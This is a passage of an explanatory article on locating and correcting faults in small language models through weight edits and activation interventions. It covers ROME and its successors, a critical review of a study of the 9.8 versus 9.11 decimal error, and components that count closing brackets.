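# Finding and correcting faults inside small language models with full access to weights and activations

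## Rewriting a stored fact with a rank-one edit

A wrong fact is the easiest error to state precisely, and researchers developed an early method for correcting one by locating a place inside the model and changing the weights there, the stored numbers that stay the same for every input. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Seattle". Suppose its owner wants it to answer "Paris" however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for this kind of task. ROME changes one weight matrix in one layer. The choice of layer comes from an experiment on activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

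### Causal tracing

The researchers run one prompt three times. In the clean run, they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads (here "Space Needle"), and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one clean activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried much of the information needed for the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of which activations restore the answer.

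Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Restoring MLP output there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention, which moves information between tokens, recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up a subject's properties once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

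### The edit, step by step

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's vector into a list of activations k. The second, W, multiplies k, and the MLP adds the product Wk to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates for each token. ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs, where k is the key and Wk is its value. If the columns of K hold all the keys from training and the columns of V hold their values, W is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V. An edit adds one more pair (k, v) while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible.

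To get the key, ROME puts the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes, reads the activations at the name's last token and averages them. To get the value, it keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

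The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k = v and otherwise minimise the squared error on the old pairs. Write C for KKᵀ, which up to a scale factor is the uncentred covariance of the keys. Since W already minimises the error without the constraint, WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of multipliers Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the two lines leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition W′k = v then fixes Λ, and the result is

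W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The added matrix is a column times a row, hence "rank one". Nobody has the full list of training keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The scale of C cancels out of the formula. (The form is not tied to facts: an AI agent has since chosen rank-one edits to repair endless repetition in a 0.8-billion-parameter model.)

Two dimensions are enough to see the weakness. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let the edit send k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. A key at right angles to it, (0, 1), still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which returned (0.6, 0.8) before, now returns (0, 1.4). No one asked for that change. For any key x the output moves by

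(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and the fraction, 0.6 here, is the overlap between x and the edited key. If (0.6, 0.8) happened to be the key of another landmark, that landmark has received 60 percent of a correction meant for the Space Needle. This is collateral damage in its simplest form, and no cleverer choice of v removes it so long as v differs from Wk.

The matrix C offers some protection, making frequent keys fairly safe and rare keys much less so. If the text sample had contained (0.6, 0.8) so often that C had the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), which is the identity plus nine further copies of that key, the same edit would shift that key's output only to about (0.51, 0.89). Other facts about the edited subject are the least protected. ROME's key depends on the name "Space Needle" and not on the question, so the tower's height and architect have nearly the same key as its city,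 with an overlap close to 1. These facts survive only to the extent that the new v happens to preserve them.

### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records that each replace a true fact with a false one to which the model gives a low probability. After each of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. It was for 100.0 percent of edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For prompts about neighbouring subjects (other things in Seattle, say), the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Over 2,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the new answer was more probable for 99.9 percent of edited prompts and 99.1 percent of paraphrases. The true answer was more probable for 78.9 percent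 of neighbouring prompts, compared with 83.0 percent before editing. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J also installed every new fact, but the true answer was then more probable for only 10.3 percent of neighbouring prompts.

So a single edit lowers the score on neighbouring facts by three or four points, which is a good trade. The scores are biased because every CounterFact edit inserts a falsehood. They measure how firmly one can overwrite an answer, and only indirectly how often one would repair a real error. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Fifteen volunteers who compared generated text found ROME's output more consistent with the inserted fact than that of a constrained form of fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

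ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, takes many at once and, by their account, scales to about a hundred times more edits than other approaches of the time. It spreads the correction over several MLP layers. In each of them, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets out, the update is

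ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ and V₁ now hold the new keys and values side by side. The strict demand W′k = v has become a compromise between new facts and old ones. In the two-dimensional example this formula sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), half of the way to its target, and (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1), which is half of the earlier damage. A heavier C protects more and corrects less.

### Whether tracing finds the layer to edit

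ROME's success seemed to prove that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it separately at each of nine layers. If tracing located the fact, edits should work best in the layers where restoring an activation had the largest effect.

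Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 percent. Much of the explained variance probably comes from one bad layer, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Editing therefore works at nearly any layer, and tracing does not help to choose among them.

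Hase and colleagues then looked for settings where the connection would hold, repeating the analysis with MEMIT, two kinds of constrained fine-tuning, and four other tasks, among them erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. It did best on an artificial task that forces the right answer onto the same noisy input that tracing uses. They suggest that this is because information builds up in the residual stream layer after layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They did not test this hypothesis, and they point out a difficulty with it: later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters ought to matter.

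Part of the original claim still holds. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues also found that, averaged over many facts, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers, around the 18th. Tracing is therefore a reasonable way to set a default, but the result is discouraging for someone who hopes tracing will show where to intervene to correct one particular wrong answer.

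### Facts that follow from the edited one

Editing a fact is of limited use if the model doesn't also update the facts that follow from it. When Lionel Messi changes teams, his league changes, and probably his country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, with 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions. Some test logical consequences (a new sibling has the same mother), some require combining the edited fact with another, and some use another name for the subject. The rest check that the edit hasn't altered facts it should leave unchanged. The scoring is lenient toward the editing methods, because it counts only edits that took hold and only questions for which the model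 could produce the required facts before the edit.

Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, ranged from 38 to 66 percent depending on the model and subset. The editors handled alternative names well, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. Accuracy on logical consequences varied widely. ROME on GPT-J got 53.8 percent of them right for random subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more connected facts to update.

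A ROME edit often damages other facts about the same subject, which it should leave alone. GPT-2 XL had answered every question about these facts correctly before editing, but its accuracy averaged 37.6 percent after a ROME edit and 39.1 percent after a MEMIT edit. One would expect this loss from a key that encodes only the subject's name. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts barely detect it because they ask about different subjects. Cohen and colleagues also read through 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In 20.5 percent of them, the model still gave the old answer. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated.

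Cohen and colleagues ran ROME on six models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters, and accuracy rose with size. The models come from several families with different training data, so size may not be the whole cause. Putting the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", helped LLaMA more than any change of editor. This method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and it made LLaMA competitive with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It requires no weight edits or access to weights, but someone has to know which fact belongs in which prompt and put it there every time.

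### Editing the circuit that uses the fact

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct attempt to repair this failure inside the weights. It starts from the observation that answering a two-step question engages components that a one-step question does not. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), these extra components are mostly in the middle and late layers, so editing only the early MLPs that ROME and MEMIT usually target leaves them unchanged. Some of the attention heads in these layers, the units that move information between tokens, mainly affect the intermediate answer (the country, in "the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen"), and others mainly affect the final one.

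MCircKE identifies the circuit, the connected set of components that carries out the whole inference. It compares the multi-step question with a copy that has a different subject, Lionel Messi in place of Santos. For each connection between two components, it multiplies the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between the prompts. A large product indicates that the connection matters to the answer. MCircKE keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices they involve, with all other weights frozen. It trains only on the edited fact in its one-step form.

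Zhao and colleagues tested it on 3,000 edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps to answer. The strongest competing method was CaKE (2025), which fine-tunes the model on synthetic multi-step questions about the new fact.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0 (53.0) | 35.0 (71.7) | 50.4 (64.9) |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5 (61.5) | 40.5 (76.7) | 49.0 (73.9) |
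| GPT-J | 23.2 (52.5) | 56.3 (85.3) | 59.3 (85.2) |

*Percentage of multi-step questions answered correctly after the edit; in brackets, percentage of one-step questions about the edited fact.*

The gap between stating a fact and using it narrows considerably, though even the best editor misses about four multi-step questions in ten. The lead over CaKE also shrinks from 15 points to 8 to 3 as the models grow. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results leave open whether finding the circuit is still worth the effort at 7 or 8 billion parameters, or whether more varied training data would work as well. The edits changed general benchmark scores very little, by 0.10 percent on MMLU (general knowledge) and 0.24 percent on CommonsenseQA.

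An ablation on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large is relevant to the older dispute about localization. Training the circuit gave a score of 67.7 percent on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3 percent for training the whole model, 26.0 percent for training only the MLPs, and 15.1 percent for training a random set of connections as large as the circuit. This suggests that location starts to matter once the new fact has to feed into further computation. The result is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts how well a single answer can be overwritten.

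The user has to know beforehand which inference the fact should support, because the circuit search begins from the multi-step question. Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits, and they say that computing gradients for every connection may require too much computation for real-time editing of very large models. They also found that circuits for different facts overlap far more than random sets of the same size would, which may allow later edits to reuse earlier searches.

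### Thousands of edits in a row

A model in use needs corrections one after another, and early editing methods handled this badly. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that the score on neighbouring facts fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT. Models edited with ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT. Occasionally, a single ROME edit immediately broke the model, which then repeated one word endlessly and lost its ability to do unrelated tasks.

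Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these sudden collapses to the published code. The formula uses the same key everywhere, an average over random prefixes. The code used that average in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others, including for one of the two keys in the denominator. With matching keys, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive and cannot vanish for a key of ordinary length. With two different keys, it can come close to zero. For example, if C is the identity and two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, dividing by 0.1 instead of 1 makes the update ten times larger. Using the averaged key everywhere made the updates orders of magnitude smaller and ended the sudden collapses. The table shows GPT-J after 5,000 edits, either separately or in sequence on the same model.

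| Version of ROME | New fact preferred | Also under paraphrase | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Corrected code, separate edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Corrected code, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

Editing in sequence lowered the combined score, a harmonic mean of the three columns, by 32 points with the original code (89.3 to 57.5) and by 12 with the corrected code (92.2 to 80.2). By that measure, the mismatch accounts for a little over 60 percent of the loss. The correction restored almost all of the inserted facts but did little for their neighbours, whose score fell 24 points with the original code and still fell 21 with the corrected code. The remaining loss is consistent with the formula, since every edit moves overlapping keys a little and 5,000 small movements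 add up. Gupta and colleagues call the remaining degradation an inherent limitation of ROME.

All of this is history in a field that now routinely tests 10,000 edits or more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, noticed that MEMIT copes with 10,000 facts if it receives them in one batch, whereas MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit both fail after 2,000 on LLaMA3-8B when the facts arrive singly. So they derived a sequential update that lands, after every edit, on exactly the matrix that one big batch would have produced. With ΔW for the total change so far and k and v for the new pair, each step adds

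(v − W₀k − ΔW k) kᵀA⁻¹

where W₀ is the original matrix and A is C plus the contributions of all edited keys, old and new. The term ΔW k subtracts whatever earlier edits already do to the new key, and A protects the earlier edits from the new one. Liu and colleagues also proved bounds on how large the weights can grow, provided that keys and corrections stay bounded. Editors that ignore past edits can drift in proportion to the number of edits, and editors that only protect past keys can drift with its logarithm. The batch-equivalent version stays under a fixed ceiling. Exact equivalence holds for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently, and the user has to keep a copy of the original weights.

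After 10,000 single edits from CounterFact, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer in 91.3 percent of cases. Its MMLU score was 70.5 percent, down from 72.5 after the first 1,000 edits, so the model was far from collapse. But the edits carried over to paraphrases only 49.0 percent of the time, and the score for leaving unrelated prompts unchanged was 8.8 percent, down from 11.3 at 1,000 edits. The published table has no value for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of that low score is due to damage and how much to strict scoring. On ZsRE, a question-answering set, the scores were 90.9 percent for the edited prompts, 84.5 for paraphrases and 37.2 for unrelated prompts. General benchmark scores can evidently stay high while individual facts change, and none of these editors guarantees which outputs will stay the same, as some repair methods for text classifiers do.

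Ten thousand edits to LLaMA-3-8B took 9 hours, a little over 3 seconds each, compared with 16 hours for MEMIT. A faster way of updating the inverse of A is mathematically equivalent, but rounding errors lowered its success rate on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits from 91.3 to 81.2 percent.

Others explain the collapse differently and stabilise the model by other means. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link a model's general abilities to the dominant singular directions of its weight matrices, the few directions along which a matrix stretches its input most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Their add-on, REVIVE, protects them, and they report that it better preserves the model's abilities in runs of up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of two other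 editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits to a normalization step applied throughout the sequence. Removing this step caused immediate collapse, while keeping it meant that early edits made later ones easier. These accounts are compatible, since all of them involve keeping the accumulated change out of directions that the model relies on.

Editing several facts about one subject remains harder, as expected when the facts share a key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, an editor designed for this case, which scored 67.3 percent overall on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2 percent after 40. The gap between 40 edits and 20,000 shows how much the choice of test matters.

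*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining circuit-based and sequential editing. It uses transcoders to find a sparse circuit for each fact, and edits only that circuit. A transcoder is a network that approximates an MLP using a small number of active features, directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable, such as "multiplication". On Gemma2, Qwen3 and Llama3.1, the paper reports that scores on MMLU and the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K held up after 3,000 successive edits, while scores under other methods deteriorated. Neither benchmark tests whether the model can still use an edited fact as a step in a longer inference.

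## The 9.8 versus 9.11 error and the replacement of attention output in one layer

ROME makes a model give a new answer in place of its old one. Some errors can be corrected without new information, because the model already answers correctly when the question comes in another form. Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, often says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that this error depends on the prompt's format. When the question ended with "Answer:" (the simple format), the model was right in all 1,000 runs. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model was wrong in all 1,000. In the model's official chat format, it was wrong in 95 percent of runs.

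The two numbers are the same each time, so the difference in answers must come from the format. This makes the error convenient to study, because one can compare a correct run and a wrong run of the same question layer by layer.

### From layer 25 back to layer 10

Sandoval began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, showing which word the model would choose if it stopped there. The two runs looked similarly uncertain until layer 25 of 32. At that point "9", the start of the right answer, became the top candidate in the simple format. In the Q&A format "both" had a probability of 36.5 percent and "9" only 0.3 percent. (For "9" in the simple format, the text gives 22.2 percent and a figure caption 58.5.)

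The layer where a difference becomes visible may not be the one that causes it, so Sandoval used activation patching, copying activations from the correct run into the failing one. Copying the whole output of layer 25 or nearby layers produced gibberish such as "://" and "php". He concludes that the two formats use incompatible internal representations.

A simpler explanation for the gibberish is that the copy was incomplete or misaligned. If one copies a layer's complete output at every token, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the correct run, so they must produce the same next word. According to the appendix, Sandoval copied position by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. Both failing formats put extra tokens before the question, so this method places a vector computed for one word at the position of a different word.

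Sandoval then copied only what attention adds in a single layer from the simple run into the Q&A run, and let the MLP process it as usual. At layer 10, this gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs. At layers 6 to 9 the answer stayed wrong or became ambiguous, and at layers 11 to 28 it stayed wrong. Copying from the Q&A run into the simple one produced the error every time. Sandoval also ruled out the share of attention output coming from format tokens as the cause. At layer 10 that share was 75.6 percent in failing runs and 59.4 percent in working ones, but varying it between 40 and 60 percent had no effect on the error.

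The two-way result is the best evidence in the study, though the misalignment affects it too. Vectors meant for neighbouring words disturb the model, and when only two answers are likely, a disturbance may produce the right one by chance. Copying layer 10's attention from an unrelated prompt would test this, but the controls in the appendix all concern neurons. It is also unclear what Sandoval copied. The main text describes attention's output, while the appendix describes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from the others but not the information it receives.

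### The claim about even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads repairs the answer, but copying seven or fewer never does. Copying all 16 odd-numbered heads does not repair it either. He concludes that even heads compare numbers and suggests that transformers may organise their work this way in general.

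This is hard to believe, because a head's number is only a label. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads form eight groups of four, and those in each group share part of their weights. Swapping two heads within a group, along with the weights that belong to each, leaves the model's output unchanged, so nothing in training favours even-numbered heads. If two heads in every group did the comparing, the chance that they would be the even-numbered ones in all eight groups would be 1 in 6⁸, or about 1 in 1.7 million. A pattern this regular more likely comes from the code that selects the heads, though only a rerun could confirm that.

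Some of Sandoval's own measurements also fit his account poorly. Attention differed most between formats in head 27, which is odd-numbered. He counts 59 percent of the heads as showing "bug fixing patterns", or about 19 of 32, so some of them must be odd. He writes in his introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success, but a few lines later he writes that eight are enough. One table lists a 0 percent success rate for single heads, while a figure caption lists 100 percent for each even head used alone.

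There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16. The appendix says that Sandoval tested every subset of the even heads, including all of these, and every subset of the odd heads, 50 times each, which comes to about 6.6 million runs. He puts the computing time for the whole study at four to five hours on an A100 graphics processor handling one prompt at a time. An A100 needs about 8 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights, which it must do for every token, so even one-word answers would take more than 14 hours. Running each subset once would have been feasible, but the paper describes 50 runs of each and does not list results for individual subsets.

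Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight heads is inconsistent with that threshold. He used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, and found five features that he says must all be active for a correct comparison. In his account, each even head contributes to two or three of these features, so eight heads guarantee all five and seven guarantee only four. But choosing one head that activates each feature would cover all five with at most five heads, so if the explanation were right, some sets of five would work.

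The labels on these features are doubtful as well. In the main text, features 25523 and 22441 belong to layer 10 and detect the Q&A format, but in the appendix, features with the same indices and almost the same amplification belong to layer 13 and handle numbers. SAEs for different layers have separate indices, so these cannot be the same features.

Sandoval found a second threshold when he replaced only part of the attention pattern, in steps of 10 percent. Below 60 percent nothing changed, and from 60 percent upward every run was right. He takes this as a sign of discrete modes of computation, but a gradual change in the scores would produce the same threshold, because the model always prints whichever answer scores higher. Suppose "9.11" leads by 1.1 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) and a full replacement shifts the difference by 2 logits in favor of "9.8".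 Replacing half the pattern would shift it by 1.0 and leave the printed answer wrong, while replacing 60 percent would shift it by 1.2 and make the answer right.

Measuring the wrong answer's lead in logits would settle this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) measures it for sign errors in mathematics, in models far larger than Llama-3.1-8B. On 147 held-out determinant errors, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits on average. The best single attention head had less than 7 percent of the MLPs' joint effect and corrected no errors. Switching off all the attention in layer 77 of a Qwen model also corrected none. These results do not refute Sandoval, because sign errors differ from the decimal error, but they give little reason to expect that the fault, the internal cause of an error, usually lies in one layer's attention.

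### How many observations there are

Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable next token. Running the same prompt 1,000 times at this setting is close to a single observation, but his 95 percent confidence interval of 99.7 to 100 percent treats the runs as independent. Rounding can make such runs differ slightly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured maximum discrepancies of 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, after changing the batch size and recomputing without stored intermediate results. But Sandoval kept the batch size at 1, so the 95 percent error rate in the chat format remains unexplained. His appendix compares six models and reports several error rates of 95, 85 or 25 percent from ten runs each, though ten runs can only yield multiples of 10 percent.

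Different numbers would be better evidence than repetitions, and Sandoval tried five pairs.

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Q&A format after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8, 9.11 | right | wrong | right |
| 8.7, 8.12 | right | right | no error to repair |
| 7.85, 7.9 | right | right | no error to repair |
| 3.4, 3.25 | right | right | no error to repair |
| 10.9, 10.11 | unclear | wrong | wrong |

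Two pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval nevertheless writes that it succeeds whenever the error occurs, gives its success rate as 80 percent of the tested pairs, and counts four successes out of five in the appendix. He attributes the failure on 10.9 and 10.11 to how the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens. Based on the table, the more basic reason seems to be that the simple format produced no clearly correct run to copy from.

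NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, said in a news item, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, that the repair improved accuracy by 60 percent and did not affect overall performance. In the paper, 60 percent is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced, and Sandoval reports no scores on other tasks with the repair in place. As of October 2026, the study appears to have no published replication or criticism. Sandoval links to his code, so the central result should be easy to check, although the address for his precomputed activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

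### Needing a correct run first

Even if every number in the study held up, the method would be of little use as a correction. It copies activations from a run that already answers correctly, so the user has to know which format works and run the question in that format too, which already gives the answer. Rewording the prompt achieves the same result with half the computation and without access to the model's internals. Unlike a ROME edit, Sandoval's repair does not affect later prompts. A lasting correction would require a fixed vector or weight edit that has the same effect on numbers it was not derived from.

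Ordinary training can do this for a related error. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 55.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the right answer 94.8 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised the model's own accuracy to 96.4 percent on held-out pairs. Adding the probe's error to the training objective helped most of the seven models they trained, but it left Llama at 95.8 percent, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Yuchi and colleagues also mention that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 percent accuracy, which fits the three pairs in Sandoval's table that produced no errors. The decimal error seems to be confined to particular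 numbers and wordings.

### Bible verses and dates

The research lab Transluce had worked on the same error in the same model a year earlier. In October 2024, a team that included Kevin Meng, who also worked on ROME, released its Monitor tool, which shows which neurons (single units inside the MLPs) are active on a prompt and lets the user turn them up or down. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produced the database Monitor relies on, using a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

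For 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor showed groups of neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. The suggested explanation is that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. According to Sandoval, turning these neurons down reduced the error rate by 21 percent. He does not say whether this means percentage points or a fifth of the errors, but either most of the errors evidently remained or the starting rate was low. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the laboratory's founders, a user gives one anecdote of a similar fix, involving a single word. The model said that "berry" contains no letter r, and suppressing neurons for currency and Indian cities (rupees are written "Rs") produced the correct answer of two.

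Sandoval tried the neuron approach and reports that it failed. He chose eight neurons that were more active in the chat format than in a format that gives the correct answer, and adding the difference back at up to ten times its size never corrected the answer. But the appendix lists the Q&A prompt as the working format for these experiments, and according to the main text, that prompt always fails. If he used it, he was subtracting one wrong run from another, and the failure is no evidence against Transluce's account.

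Other explanations concern how the model represents numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", so that the model compares 11 with a single digit. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generates this faulty reasoning explicitly, writing that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that models represent each digit separately instead of storing the number's overall value, and Sandoval starts from this finding. These accounts explain why a model might make the mistake, but not why Llama gets 8.7 and 8.12 right or why the word "Answer:" should help.

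Sandoval and Transluce describe the error differently, but both assume that the model can compare the two numbers and that something irrelevant interferes. Both also intervene while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Their explanations could both be true. Attention in layer 10 determines what each token receives from earlier tokens, and MLP neurons from that layer onward respond to the result. If the Q&A format causes attention to bring in information that makes "9.11" resemble a verse or a date, replacing attention's output would reduce the activity of the neurons that Transluce suppressed by hand.

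### An experiment to separate the two accounts

An experimenter would start with several hundred pairs of decimals and keep those the model compares incorrectly in the Q&A format but correctly in the simple one. They would then align the two prompts word by word, replace layer 10's attention output, and record the activations of the verse and date neurons. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model features, lists an SAE feature for chapter and verse markers at layer 11 of this model, and that feature's activation could serve as a second measurement.

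The decisive test is to repeat the replacement while holding those neurons at their values from the failing run. If the error returns, the attention repair works through the neurons, and the two accounts describe successive stages of one fault. If the answer stays right, attention affects it through other parts of the model. Running the same test on random neurons from the same layers would show whether holding any neurons fixed brings the error back.

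Another test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to change the numbers. If the model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should also get 9.8 versus 9.75 wrong, because 75 is greater than 8. But no month has 75 days and very few Bible chapters have 75 verses, so if verses and dates cause the error, it should mostly disappear for such pairs.

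## Unbalanced brackets and the components that get them right or wrong

Sandoval's repair of the decimal error requires a run in which the model already answers correctly. Correcting a model by strengthening components already inside it doesn't require such a run, and researchers have tried this on a simpler error, the wrong number of closing brackets in a line of code. Each line has one correct number, which is easy to check, but small models still get it wrong. In one test, GPT-2 XL failed every time to produce the four closing brackets needed to complete "print(str(str(str(819".

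Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined this error in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that the models contain components that pick the right number of brackets, but that many less reliable components outweigh these by raising the scores of wrong answers.

### What each component adds to the answer

Every test prompt consists of a comment such as "#print the string 819", followed by a line that applies "print" and up to three nested "str" functions to that number. The models' tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so a model has to pick one of four tokens in a single step.

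The scores of these tokens are roughly the sum of contributions from attention heads and neurons. Rai and colleagues isolated each contribution with the logit lens, which Sandoval had applied to the whole residual stream. They multiplied the vector h that one head or neuron adds at the last token by W, the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores. The product hᵀW is how much that component raises or lowers each token's score. They counted a component as right on a prompt if it added at least as much to the correct token's score as to each of the other three.

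On this measure, a head that promotes ")))" on every input scores 100 percent without counting anything if all the prompts in a test need three brackets. Rai and colleagues therefore tested each component on all four lengths, and called it a sound mechanism only if it reached 70 percent accuracy on more than one. Few components met this standard. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model specialised in code, 27 were accurate on one length, six on two and one on all four. That last head, in layer 30, was right almost every time, while the whole model was right 96 percent of the time. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. None of the other six models had a head accurate on all four lengths.

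Neurons did worse because each one adds a fixed vector multiplied by a positive or negative number, so it can only promote one set of tokens or the opposite set. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes ")" when its multiplier is negative, and both ")))" and "))))" when it is positive. Rai and colleagues infer that a neuron can be accurate on at most two lengths of closing-bracket token.

The study also measured how selective the components are, counting a component as promoting a token if it gives that token at least half of its highest score for any token. A few components promoted the right token on most of the prompts that needed it, but none did so only on those prompts. Most components that boost the right answer also boost wrong ones.

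### Three components against one

Suppose a line needs four brackets and four components contribute to the choice. One head is reliable and the other three components are not.

| Contribution | Added to "))))" | Added to ")))" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Each of three unreliable components | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Total with the reliable head multiplied by 1.5 | 4.8 | 4.35 |

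The reliable head favours the right token, "))))", by 1.5. The other three each favour the wrong one, ")))", by 0.6, which adds up to 1.8, so the model prints three brackets. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.5 raises its margin to 2.25, and the model prints four. Any factor above 1.2 is enough. On a line that needs three brackets, the reliable head favours ")))", so strengthening it reinforces the right answer. Strengthening a component that always favours "))))" would fix the first line but could break the second.

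### Strengthening the better heads

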